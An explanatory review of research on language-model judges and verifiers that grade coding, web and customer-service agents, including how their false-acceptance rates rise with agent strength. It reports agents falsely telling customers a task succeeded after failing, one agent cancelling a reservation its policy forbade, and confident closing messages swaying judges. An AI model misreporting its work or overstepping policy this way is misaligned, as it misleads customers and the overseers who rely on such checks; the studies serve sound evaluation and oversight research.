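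The judges' inconsistency can't explain the trend either. When Li showed them some of the same patches again, they gave the same verdict 88% to 92% of the time, and random flips would blur the differences between agents. Favouritism towards a judge's own model family also explains the trend poorly, since two of the judges are from OpenAI and one is from Google, while the agents use models from at least eight developers.

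Differences in style remain a possible explanation. Stronger agents tend to be newer, and newer models may write code that judges find convincing for reasons unrelated to how well the models solve issues. The study did not vary agents' strength while keeping everything else about their patches the same.

### A second set of agents on the same issues

After finishing the first version of the paper, Li repeated the analysis, using the same judges and prompt, with eight agents built on OpenHands, a different and more elaborate program for running coding agents. These agents resolved between 50% and 73% of the issues.

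| Judge | Failed patches accepted, lowest and highest agent | Correlation of success with false acceptance (within-task) | Correlation of success with discrimination (within-task) | False acceptance: top four agents minus bottom four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 33.6% to 78.8% | +0.976 | −0.952 | 21.6 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 23.0% to 81.8% | +0.905 | −0.976 | 27.6 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 9.4% to 57.6% | +0.952 | −0.881 | 18.4 points |
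| Average | | +0.944 | −0.937 | |

The correlations are even higher than in the main study. Only four of the 40,320 possible orders of the eight agents would give an average correlation with false acceptance as extreme as the observed one. The average stays above +0.91 whichever agent Li leaves out, so the result does not depend on any single agent.

So the pattern doesn't depend on mini-SWE-agent. But the follow-up uses the same 250 issues and tests. If some of the tests are faulty, or if these issues happen to lead agents to wrong fixes that look plausible, the second set of agents would reproduce the result for the same reason. The judges may also have seen the issues and their solutions during training, which would be equally true in both experiments. The follow-up is therefore good evidence about a second group of agents, but almost none about other coding tasks.

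The study also has smaller weaknesses. Li designed the follow-up after seeing the main result. Besides using different underlying models, the eight submissions differ in date, computing budget and whether they used a second model to pick the best attempt. One submission labelled as a 30-billion-parameter model may be mislabelled, because its files contain the name of a 480-billion-parameter model.

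### Must the agent be stronger than the judge?

The comparison so far has been between stronger and weaker agents, not between agents and judges. A judge could become less accurate as agents improve even if it were stronger than all of them.

GPT-5 mini is the easiest judge to compare with the agents, because it also appears among the 35 agents. It resolved 62.4% of the issues with one version of mini-SWE-agent and 56.4% with a later one. It judged at least 18 agents that scored above 62.4%, including Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5, which both reached 77.6%, and at least seven that scored below 56.4%.

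Li gives no such score for GPT-6 Sol, so the main evidence that it was stronger than the agents is release order. The newest OpenAI model among the agents is GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which belongs to an earlier generation. The OpenHands agents are older still. The last of them dates from August 2025, and they include a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024 and Devstral Small. Li also describes GPT-6 Sol as a frontier judge. Release order is weaker evidence than a score on the same issues, but GPT-6 Sol was very likely stronger than all eight OpenHands agents, and probably stronger than all 35 agents in the main study.

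It is harder to tell whether Gemini 3.5 Flash is stronger or weaker than the best agents. It is from a later generation than Gemini 3 Pro, which resolved 72.0% of the issues, but Flash models are Google's smaller, cheaper ones.

Judges' tendency to accept more failures from stronger agents evidently doesn't start at the point where the agent overtakes the judge. If it did, GPT-6 Sol should show no trend, but it shows one as clearly as the other judges do. Its correlation of +0.952 for the eight OpenHands agents means that ranking them by success and ranking them by how readily GPT-6 Sol accepts their failures gives the same order except for two swaps between neighbours. For GPT-5 mini, which outscores three of these agents and is outscored by five, there is only one such swap.

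The study mainly finds that stronger agents' mistakes are harder to spot, apparently for strong judges as well as weak ones. A team that always used a judge better than its agent could still see false acceptances rise with each agent upgrade. Judge strength may affect how high the false-acceptance rate starts, since GPT-6 Sol's median rate is about 26 points below those of the other two judges.

It is unclear whether the choice of judge also affects how fast the false acceptance rate rises. The rank correlations only measure how consistently the rate rises with agents' success, not by how much. In the main study, the difference in the rate between strong and weak agents is similar for the three judges, at 21 to 26 points. Among the OpenHands agents, GPT-6 Sol has the smallest difference (18.4 points) and Gemini the largest (27.6), which might mean that a better judge is less affected. But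 GPT-6 Sol also starts from a lower rate. Between the OpenHands agents with its lowest and highest rates, its false acceptance grows about sixfold, from 9.4% to 57.6%, while GPT-5 mini's little more than doubles. GPT-6 Sol therefore looks less affected in percentage points but more affected in ratios, and three judges are too few to settle which description is better.

### Failures on easy and hard issues

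Both the agent's strength and the task help predict whether a judge will catch the agent's failure. The coding results contradict the web results on the task's effect.

For each failed patch, Li calculated the share of the other 34 agents that solved the same issue. Judges were much better at rejecting failed patches on issues that most agents solved. Between issues that no other agent solved and issues that all of them solved, the false acceptance rate falls by 48 percentage points for Gemini, 38 for GPT-5 mini and 39 for GPT-6 Sol. Adjusting for differences between agents and between projects roughly halves these drops, to 20–24 points, but none of the uncertainty intervals includes zero.

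On AgentRewardBench the relation went the other way. The language-model judges accepted 12.4% of failed runs on web tasks that no other agent solved, and between 23% and 26% on tasks that at least one other agent solved. This result is less certain because the tasks come from several benchmarks that differ in difficulty. After Li controlled for the benchmark and the agent, the relation remained positive for all 15 evaluators but was distinguishable from zero for only four. Li still considered it strong enough to predict the same direction for coding, but that prediction was wrong.

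The coding results don't support the idea that failures on easier tasks are near misses and therefore easy to mistake for successes. The share of other agents that solved a task measures how easy the task is, not how close a particular failed attempt came to being correct.

The difference has plausible explanations, though Li tests none of them. An easy coding issue often has one natural fix, so a judge may be able to work it out and notice when a patch departs from it. On a hard issue, the judge has no answer of its own to compare with. On the web, a task that no agent completes may be one where the agents get stuck, which is easy to see from the last page.

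Wrong labels could also make the two results differ. If a coding issue's tests require a detail that is missing from the issue, hardly any agent will pass them, and judges that accept correct patches will appear to be accepting failures. This would raise apparent false acceptance on the issues that no agent solves. In web runs, experts may occasionally label a real success as a failure. This happens most often where successes are common, so it would raise apparent false acceptance on the easier tasks.

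Whatever its cause, the task effect makes raw error rates overstate how much false acceptance rises with agent success for coding agents, and understate it for web agents. Strong coding agents fail mostly on hard issues, where judges accept more failures from every agent, so the task effect adds to the agent effect. Without a control for the issue, false acceptance correlates with agent success at between +0.848 and +0.899 for the three judges, slightly higher than the within-task correlations. On web tasks the two effects partly cancel, because weaker agents fail more of the tasks that others solve, and judges tend to accept those failures.

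### Are the tests to blame?

The most serious objection to the coding result is that the strong agents' patches that failed the tests may be correct. Tests in real projects were written to check one particular fix. They can require an exact error message or function name that the issue doesn't specify, so a correct patch that uses a different one will fail. As the earlier example showed, wrong labels like these can make a judge look more lenient towards stronger agents, even when the agents are compared on the same issue.

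Li examined this using another language model, GPT-5.5, as an adjudicator. Unlike the judges, it received the maintainers' patch, their changes to the tests and the list of tests that had to pass. Li withheld the judges' responses and whether the candidate patch had passed those tests. The adjudicator reviewed 489 patches in four groups, drawn evenly from the 35 agents.

| Tests | Judges | Patches reviewed | Adjudicator disagreed with the tests |
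|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Most accepted | 175 | 41 (23.4%) |
| Passed | Most rejected | 175 | 86 (49.1%) |
| Failed | All rejected | 69 | 2 (2.9%) |
| Passed | All accepted | 70 | 2 (2.9%) |

Nearly a quarter of the apparent false acceptances may be correct patches. In 18 of those 41 cases, the adjudicator said that the tests required something more specific than the issue did. The judges' false-acceptance rates are therefore probably somewhat overstated.

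The problem would affect the trend if it were worse for strong agents, but the adjudicator's disagreement with the tests on accepted failures was unrelated to the agent's success rate (rank correlation −0.003). When Li used the adjudicator's answers to correct each agent's error rates, the average false-acceptance rate fell by two to four points per judge, but its correlation with agent success barely changed. For GPT-5 mini, the judge most affected, the correlation fell from 0.848 to 0.814.

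A quarter of the accepted failures can be mislabelled without affecting the trend. Suppose a judge accepts 80 of every 100 patches labelled as failures from a strong agent and 20 of every 100 from a weak one. At the adjudicator's rates, about 19 of the strong agent's 100 patches are really correct, compared with about 7 of the weak agent's. After removing these, the judge still accepts 76% of the strong agent's real failures and 16% of the weak agent's, so the difference stays at about 60 points.

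Running the calculation backwards shows how many correct patches the tests would have to reject to produce the whole difference. If the judge accepted 20% of incorrect patches from both agents and 90% of correct ones, about 86 of the strong agent's 100 labelled failures would have to be correct. The adjudicator's rates suggest the number is closer to 19.

This is somewhat reassuring, but the adjudicator is a language model and can be wrong. It comes from the same company as two of the judges and may share their errors. Because it sees the maintainers' patch, it may fail correct patches that take a different approach. It agreed with the judges in about half of the cases where they had rejected a patch that passed the tests. The tests may often let bad patches through, or the adjudicator may be making the same mistakes as the judges, and the data can't show which. The check for a trend is also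 weak, because it rests on only five accepted failures per agent.

Human reviewers could do better, or developers could write stronger tests and rerun the patches. Li has prepared the 489 patches for two people to review without seeing the existing labels, but neither had labeled any when the preprint appeared.

### Verifiers trained on coding trajectories

The judges in Li's study are general-purpose models that read only a patch. Developers of coding agents often use verifiers instead, which are models trained on labelled runs to predict whether a new run succeeded. Most verifiers read the whole trajectory. Developers commonly use them to score several attempts at an issue and keep the one with the highest score.

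Reading more of the run isn't always an advantage. *R2E-Gym* (2025) varied whether such a verifier could see the final patch and found that it relied heavily on other parts of the trajectory, such as the agent's stated thoughts. In one example, the verifier accepted a wrong patch for SymPy, a mathematics library, and gave the most attention weight to passages of the agent's reasoning. Attention weights are an uncertain guide to why a model gives an answer, but the example resembles the web judges that accepted an agent's account of its own work.

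In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) provide the best available comparison of verifiers on weaker and stronger agents. They tested three verifiers on 16,000 runs per agent, 32 for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3-Coder-Flash solves 51.6% of the issues in a single attempt and Qwen3-Coder-Max solves 67.0%. OpenHands-LM-32B is the weakest of the three agents, since it solves only 48.8% even when the best verifier picks from 32 attempts. The table gives each verifier's AUROC.

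| Verifier | OpenHands-LM-32B (weakest agent) | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max (strongest agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym verifier | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.752 |
| DeepSWE verifier | 0.732 | 0.758 | 0.740 |
| SWE-RM | 0.748 | 0.783 | 0.768 |

All three verifiers are worst at ranking the weakest agent's runs, best with those of the middle agent, Flash, and slightly worse again with those of the strongest, Max. Their performance therefore does not decline steadily as the agents get stronger. The drop from Flash to Max is small, about 0.02, but consistent. Shum and colleagues also trained many variants of their verifier on different data, and all the reported variants did worse on Max than on Flash, typically by 0.03 to 0.06.

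These numbers are hard to compare with Li's because they don't control for which issues each agent fails. AUROC also doesn't show whether a verifier's errors are false acceptances or false rejections, and Shum and colleagues give no error rates by agent. Their verifier had trained on runs by both Qwen agents, which may have helped it judge those agents. But that can't be the only reason for its low scores on OpenHands-LM, because the two older verifiers also score lower on that agent.

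The older verifiers' scores are less reliable as probabilities when the agents are stronger. The average gap between the predicted probability of success and the actual frequency grows from 0.164 to 0.283 for the SWE-Gym verifier and from 0.118 to 0.139 for DeepSWE's. For SWE-RM, which was trained on about 100,000 runs, it shrinks from 0.080 to 0.047. The gap can grow even if a verifier recognises failures as well as before, because one trained on agents with low success rates may underestimate how often a better agent succeeds.

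Agents' runs can also be too long for a verifier to score. Only 12.5% of the runs that Shum and colleagues examined fit within the 32,000-token limit of most earlier verifiers, while 99.5% fit within 128,000 tokens. If a team keeps the same verifier as its agents' runs get longer, the verifier may therefore be unable to score many of them.

*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) tests combinations of verifiers and agents, each with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. The smaller verifier stopped improving the results once it had four attempts to choose from, while the larger one was still improving them at eight. The smaller verifier reached its limit at the same point with both agents. If the gap between judge and agent were what mattered, we would expect it to reach that limit sooner with the larger agent. But the agents were weak by later standards, with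 the larger one solving about 20% of issues in a single attempt, and the point where a curve flattens is a coarse measure.

The benefit of training is clearer. *SWE-Critix* (Hu and Chong, 2026) started with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model, and tested it on 43,445 runs by the much larger Qwen3-Coder-480B. The paper's counts imply that, before training, the model accepted 85% of both the successful and the failed runs, giving a J of zero. It rejected only 51 of the 14,704 failed runs and gave no usable verdict on the others it did not accept.

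Hu and Chong then trained it in two stages. They first trained it on explanations that GPT-5.5 had written after comparing a successful and a failed run on the same issue. This cut false acceptance to 38% but raised false rejection to 33%. They then trained it on a much larger set of runs, rewarding it whenever its verdict matched the tests. This brought false rejection back down to 15% and left false acceptance nearly unchanged at 36%, which gives a J of about 0.49.

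A small verifier can therefore learn to judge a much larger agent moderately well, although it misses more than a third of the failures. Its accuracy varies a good deal with the source of the issues, and on one of the three sources it accepted 48% of failures and rejected 33% of successes. All the runs in its training and test sets also came from the same agent, which gave it an advantage that a judge of a new agent wouldn't have. Hu and Chong leave other agents for future work.

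That gap matters because a verifier can learn the habits of one model instead of the signs of a good solution. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, found that verifiers trained only on success labels sometimes worked for one underlying model and not for others. Verifiers that also learned to recognise 24 specific behaviours, such as insufficient testing or a misunderstood request, transferred better between models. The kind of task can matter more than the model. Verifiers trained only on benchmark runs did no better than guessing on real users' requests, with an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.48, where success meant that the agent's code survived into the final version or that the maintainers accepted the change. A trained verifier can thus misjudge a new agent because it is unfamiliar, whether or not it is more capable than the old one.

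## Customer-service agents: false claims of success and a ranking reversed

The judges in Li's coding study saw only a patch, whereas a judge of a customer-service agent reads what the agent tells the customer. The agent usually ends by saying what it has done, so the judge may read that a refund "has been processed" when no refund was made. Some judges accept nearly every failed run. GPT-6 Sol, one of the strongest judges in these studies, instead rejects most of the successful runs and ranks the better of two agents below the worse one.

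### How τ-bench decides whether an agent succeeded

τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer, who may want to change a flight or return an order. The agent talks to this customer and uses tools to read and change a database. It also has a policy document, which sets out the changes it may make and how it should conduct the conversation. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that the task should have produced, and the run counts as a success if the two match. τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, keeps the airline and retail tasks and adds telecom support, where the customer can also act on the system, for example while troubleshooting a device.

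In some tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a customer who asked to cancel a reservation that the policy didn't allow the agent to cancel. The agent canceled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. A language-model judge passed this run, but the database check failed it because the reservation should still have existed.

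The database check doesn't depend on what the agent says, which makes it a useful reference for judges, but it doesn't detect rules broken along the way. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* cites work by Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), who found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes recorded on τ-bench. The check can also get the outcome wrong. Im had two people label 120 τ²-bench runs and estimated from their labels that, in about 82% of runs, the check agrees with people on whether the agent handled the task correctly. It failed work that people considered correct in 11% of runs and passed work that they considered wrong in 7%.

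### How often agents claim success after failing

In the paper *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Laksh Advani collected 9,876 runs from the public τ²-bench leaderboard. The agents used eight models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

Advani sorted the failures by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set" counted as a claim of success. "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as an admission of failure. Advani classed 616 failed runs (36%) as false claims of success and 753 (44%) as admissions of failure. The other 361 contained both kinds of phrase or neither. A person labelled 200 of the failures, and 91.5% of those labels matched the results of the phrase search.

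False claims of success made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom. This may be because the telecom customer can check the state of the system independently. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because the study has only one domain of this kind.

The share of failures that were false claims of success also varied widely among agents, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the two Claude models at 30% to 35%. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in these runs it mostly reasoned about why the requested action should have worked, without checking whether it had.

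These differences could change a judge's false-acceptance rate even if it treated all the agents alike, just as differences in task difficulty could. Suppose a judge accepted 80% of false claims and 20% of all other failures. It would accept 28% of failures from an agent with GPT-5.2's mix of failures and 67% from one with Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. A comparison of the judge's error rates on two agents could therefore reflect how openly the agents admit failure more than how capable they are. Advani doesn't compare the share of false claims with the agents' success rates, so it is unclear whether stronger agents make more of them.

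### Judges barely separate false claims from real successes

Advani tested judges on a sample of 295 of these runs, spread across the agents and domains. The sample contained roughly 95 false claims, 105 real successes and 105 admitted failures. Each judge gave a verdict on whether the agent had completed the task and a confidence level for that verdict, and Advani combined the two into a score for how likely the run was to have failed. The main test uses AUROC to measure how well this score separates the false claims from the real successes.

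The judges received several versions of the prompt. One showed the full conversation, another left out the agent's last message, and a third removed everything the agent had said but kept the customer's messages, the tool calls and their results. Two others contained instructions, one to check five criteria first, such as whether the tool calls had worked, and one to go through the conversation turn by turn. Three of the judges also received a version that added the benchmark's description of the task, including the actions expected of the agent.

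| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 0.576 | 0.488 | 0.530 | 0.478 | 0.573 |
| No last message | 0.640 | 0.521 | 0.534 | 0.554 | 0.551 |
| Checklist | 0.576 | 0.494 | 0.538 | 0.522 | 0.517 |
| No agent messages | 0.605 | 0.545 | 0.479 | 0.550 | 0.545 |
| Turn by turn | 0.590 | 0.458 | 0.500 | 0.513 | 0.535 |
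| Task description added | 0.632 | 0.529 | 0.528 | – | – |

No combination exceeds 0.65. With about 100 runs in each class, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ±0.08. Only four of the 28 results differ from chance by more than that, and all four are for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of the differences between prompts are too small to interpret.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest figure with every prompt. It is the newest of the five judges and the only one from the same generation as the agents; the other four came out before any of the eight agents. If release date is a fair proxy for capability, this result is consistent with judges doing worse when they are less capable than the agent. But reasoning ability doesn't explain the results well, since DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which both reason before answering, did little better than Llama 3.3.

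The larger problem is that the scores combine all eight agents. They don't show whether GPT-4o had more trouble with the strongest agents than with the weakest, or whether it would have judged agents from its own time any better. The study establishes that several older judges do this task poorly on newer agents' runs, but not that the gap between judges and agents is the cause.

The AUROC also excludes failures that the agent admits, which are easier for a judge to recognise. It therefore can't be compared directly with the false-acceptance rates for web and coding agents, which cover all failures. A judge that is close to guessing on false claims could still reject a good share of all failed runs.

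### Does confident language mislead the judges?

Advani argues that judges take a confident closing message as evidence that the agent did the work. The main support is that all five judges, with all five basic prompts, gave higher failure scores to admitted failures than to false claims of success. If one run of each kind were drawn at random, the admitted failure would get the higher score 70% to 82% of the time.

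This shows that the judges respond to whether an agent admits failure. It doesn't show that they are wrong to do so, because an admission is good evidence that the task failed. It also doesn't show that a confident message keeps a judge from noticing a failure it would otherwise have noticed.

An experiment in the paper's appendix tests that more directly. GPT-4o rewrote the last message of 50 admitted failures so that the agent claimed success, while its actions stayed the same. For example, an agent that had said it couldn't process a refund now said it had. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict in 11 (24%) of the 45 runs that had contained an explicit admission. Confident language can evidently produce false acceptances, but most verdicts didn't change.

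Removing the agent's messages doesn't solve the problem either. Leaving out the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640 and o3-mini's from 0.478 to 0.554, but slightly lowered DeepSeek-R1's. When all of the agent's messages were removed, the best judge reached only 0.605. Giving the judges a list of the expected actions didn't help much, although it should have made the task close to comparing two lists. This agrees with the coding experiment in which adding the agent's final message made no detectable difference on average. The judges seem to struggle mainly with checking the actions, and the closing message makes this somewhat harder.

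This dataset's labels may make the judges look worse than they are, because a "false claim" can be true. For example, an agent might cancel a reservation against the policy and then truthfully say that it has been cancelled. The phrase search still counts the run as a false claim, because the run failed and the message reports a completed action. With the basic prompt, a judge has to decide only whether the agent completed the customer's task, so it could reasonably say yes.

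The other is the length of the text. Before training the text classifiers described below, Advani cut the details of each tool call to 200 characters and each result to 300. If the judges read the same shortened runs, they may have lacked some of the evidence they needed.

### AppWorld: weak results without stronger agents

Advani repeated the test on AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Programs check whether the apps end up in the right state. Some of the agents also record a status of "success" or "fail" when they finish, so no phrase search is necessary. In 1,425 (76%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status, the agent had recorded "success". This share fell from 88% on the easiest tasks to 70% on the hardest.

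Three judges assessed 100 failed runs whose agents had recorded success and 100 whose agents had recorded failure. They saw only the sequence of calls to the apps, such as a request to read a shopping cart, and in some versions the task. GPT-4o had the best AUROC, 0.54, but only with a reminder that an agent can't complete a task that requires a change by reading data alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC fell as it received more information, from 0.37 with the calls alone to 0.29 with the task added and 0.27 with the reminder as well.

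The capability gap can't explain these results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores, although it is more than a year newer than any of the models the agents used (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder). Whatever caused the low scores on AppWorld might also have contributed to the poor results on τ²-bench, where most judges were older than the agents.

However, the two AUROCs measure different things. On τ²-bench, one class of runs succeeded and the other failed, so a perfect judge would score 1. On AppWorld, both classes failed, so a judge that called all 200 runs failures with equal confidence would be right every time but have an AUROC of 0.5. To score higher, it would have to be more certain about the failures that the agents had not admitted, and accurate judging does not require that. The AppWorld figure is therefore a poor measure of how often the judges mistook these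 failures for successes.

Advani also trained simple text classifiers to find false claims, using the frequency of single words and word pairs or, on AppWorld, the sequence of calls. On tasks absent from their training data, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on τ²-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld, well above any judge.

The classifiers had an advantage over the judges because they learned from labelled runs on the same benchmark. A classifier trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, scored only 0.66 to 0.70. The simplest classifier recovered to 0.83 after training on 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain. This resembles the gain from training on coding runs with *SWE-Critix*, even though the classifier is far simpler than any language model.

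The paper reports a more dramatic but unsound comparison, which makes the gap between the classifier and the best judge look much larger than it is. When each method flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier finds 72% of the false claims and the judge finds 13%. But the paper's precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs contained false claims, compared with about 45% of the judge's. When 45% of runs contain false claims, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false claims. The judge's 13% is still poor, since flagging runs at random would find 10%.

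### A judge that puts the worse agent first

In Li's study, which used the original τ-bench, the agents Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each attempted 155 tasks four times, giving 1,240 conversations. Four models newer than both agents judged every conversation: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol.

The judges also received the policy and the whole conversation, including tool calls and up to 4,000 characters of each result. The prompt defined a conversation as successful only if the agent made every change that the customer had requested and was entitled to, made no others, followed the policy and gave correct information.

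Even so, the judges did poorly. GPT-5 mini was lenient, accepting 57% of failed conversations and rejecting 19% of successful ones. GPT-6 Sol was strict, accepting 7% of failures and rejecting 79% of successes. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate, accepting about a quarter of failures and rejecting about a quarter of successes. The table gives each judge's J, calculated from its average error rates, and shows how its errors differed between the agents when both had the same task and outcome.

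| Judge | J | Treatment of Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.47 | Accepted its failures 22.8 points more often |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.24 | Accepted its failures 19.3 points more often |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.24 | Accepted its failures 16.6 points more often |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.14 | Accepted its successes 22.8 points less often |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the stronger agent by the database check, so three judges were more lenient towards the stronger agent's failures, the same direction as in the coding results. With only two agents, this could equally reflect some other difference between them. Claude Opus 5.5 may favour models from its own family, but that wouldn't explain why the Google judge and one of the OpenAI judges made the same kind of error.

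These errors had a large effect on the retail tasks, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 71.1% of the time and GPT-4o 62.0%. Three judges put Claude ahead but overstated its nine-point lead as 11 to 21 points. GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points, with an uncertainty interval of 11.8 to 24.1. A company relying on GPT-6 Sol would have chosen the worse agent by the benchmark's measure, and the interval would have given it no reason to doubt that choice. *GAUGE* also found judges preferring the lower-scoring agent on τ²-bench when two agents had similar scores.

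The ranking reversed because GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations (about 90%, given the success rates) but 236 of GPT-4o's (about 68%).

### Is GPT-6 Sol wrong or stricter?

Li traced much of the difference to one rule in the τ-bench policies, which forbids the agent from calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke it in every conversation, an average of 7.4 times per successful retail conversation. GPT-4o broke it in 43% of its successful retail conversations, an average of 0.5 times per conversation. The database check misses these violations because they don't change the final records.

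In one conversation, the agent confirmed a customer's identity, checked her orders and made all three requested changes correctly. GPT-6 Sol acknowledged this in its explanation but rejected the run because the agent had repeatedly written to the customer and called a tool in the same turn. It also rejected a GPT-4o conversation in which the agent exchanged the right laptop, because the agent hadn't reminded the customer to confirm that the list of items was complete.

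A keyword search found the same-turn rule in 31.7% of GPT-6 Sol's explanations for rejecting Claude's successes, or about 111 conversations, and in none of its explanations for rejecting GPT-4o's. If GPT-6 Sol had accepted those 111 conversations, it would have accepted about 39% of Claude's successes and 32% of GPT-4o's. It would then no longer have favoured GPT-4o's successful runs, so this rule alone may account for the reversal. The calculation is rough, since an explanation can give several reasons for a rejection and may not reveal what caused it. Li also looked for this pattern only after seeing the results.

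GPT-6 Sol's verdicts are clearly wrong as predictions of the database check. But it was told to judge whether the agent had followed the policy, and Claude had not. Under a strict reading of the policy, every Claude conversation fails and GPT-4o is the better agent. Li concludes that the judge and the reference were measuring different things, and that the developer has to decide which one matters. A developer who only wants correct refunds might ignore the same-turn rule, while one whose software can't handle a message and a tool call together might consider it essential.

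However, GPT-6 Sol didn't apply the stricter standard consistently. It accepted about 41 of Claude's successful conversations, even though all of them broke the rule, and it didn't mention the rule in most of its rejections. It also never cited the rule against GPT-4o's successes, many of which broke it too. Some of its verdicts therefore look like errors by either standard.

Combining the four judges' verdicts corrected the retail comparison. When a conversation counted as a success only if at least three judges accepted it, the judged difference between the agents was within half a point of the true difference. This worked because GPT-6 Sol was biased in the opposite direction from the other three judges. Voting can't be relied on to correct comparisons in general. It did not remove the problem on the coding tasks, where all the judges were more lenient towards the stronger agents.

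### What happens when a judge receives the policy

Im tested the policy's role more directly by running the same judges with and without it. The study covers 2,160 τ²-bench runs by two agents, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1, on airline and retail tasks.

The main judge was GPT-4.1 mini without the policy. It accepted 929 of the 1,007 runs that failed the database check (92%) and 1,136 of the 1,153 that passed (99%), for a J of about 0.06. When it judged the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98% of the time, so randomness caused few of its errors.

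The judge's agreement with the database check ranged from 49% for GPT-4.1 mini's airline runs to 68% for GPT-4.1's retail runs. Because the judge accepted 96% of all runs, the difference mostly reflects how many runs succeeded in each group rather than better judging of the stronger agent.

Im then tried GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the 120 runs that people had labelled. In 11 of them, the agent had made a database change it should not have made, like the cancelled reservation. In 55, the annotators found nothing wrong with the outcome, the agent's compliance with the policy or its decision about whether to change the database.

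| Judge | Policy in the prompt | Forbidden changes accepted (of 11) | Correct runs rejected (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Yes | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0 | 40 |

Giving the two weaker judges the policy made almost no difference. They still accepted nearly every change it forbade. All the judges in this test read the full conversation, so missing evidence can't explain the result.

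GPT-5.6 Sol did use the policy, but its verdicts became less useful overall. It caught all 11 forbidden changes but also rejected 73% of the correct runs, close to GPT-6 Sol's 79% in Li's test. The result was similar for a wider group of failures, the 53 runs in which the annotators judged that the agent had either made a wrong change to the database or failed to make a necessary one. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 19 of these 53 runs and 44 of the 55 correct ones. With the policy, it accepted two of the 53 and 15 of the 55. A rough J calculated from these two groups fell from about 0.44 to 0.23. The 120 runs were not a simple random sample, so these figures describe the labelled set and not τ²-bench as a whole.

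The annotators had also read the policy and considered these 55 runs compliant, which makes it harder to defend the strict verdicts as a mere difference of standard. But their criterion was closer to the database check than to the full policy. After disagreeing often in the first round, they decided to count a run as compliant if its final state followed the policy, even if the agent had made mistakes on the way. They might therefore have passed a run that broke a procedural rule like the one on tool calls. The two annotators, the author and a colleague, also agreed on compliance only 74% of the time in the second round. Establishing how many of the 40 rejections were mistakes would require a label for each rule in the policy.

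Im compares the judges with a simple program that is told whether a task calls for a change to the database and checks whether one occurred. The program caught all 11 forbidden changes, but this was certain in advance because these cases were defined partly by an unexpected change. More informatively, it caught only 24 of the 53 runs with a wrong decision. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made a change when one was expected, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

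Together, the two studies suggest that it is risky to compare judges of different strength with one prompt. A weaker judge may ignore an instruction to enforce the policy while a stronger one takes it literally. Their error rates would then differ partly because they applied different standards to the same runs.

### Defects that a judge noticed but nobody counted

In a working product, a failure can also go unreported after the judge has noticed it. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an ordering agent that their company runs for a Singapore coffee brand. They compared its automatic checks with a full human review of test conversations. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the automatic checks had caught two of them. In a larger batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the checks flagged none.

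These figures are little evidence of the judge's ability, because the check that decides whether a conversation passes never uses the judge's scores. It responds only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge had written a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 described problems with the customer's cart or with order confirmation, such as an agent that fails to place an order after a clear "confirm". The judge could score only the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of those 114 notes under tone of voice. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the 0% to a fault in how they had connected the judge to the check. The study doesn't compare weaker and stronger agents or judges, so it gives no evidence about the capability gap.

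## Tool-calling plans: six judges and five generators

Most of the studies so far varied only the agent or only the judge. AgentJudgeBench, released by Verma and colleagues at ServiceNow in August 2026, varies both. Each of six judges assesses the work of all five models, so the benchmark can test whether a weak judge does especially badly on a strong model's work.

That work is simpler than a web or coding agent's. The model, called a generator, reads a request and a list of tools and writes out the calls it would make. The calls are never run, so the generator never sees a result or gets a chance to correct a mistake. The judge scores only this plan, since there is no trajectory, closing message or final state.

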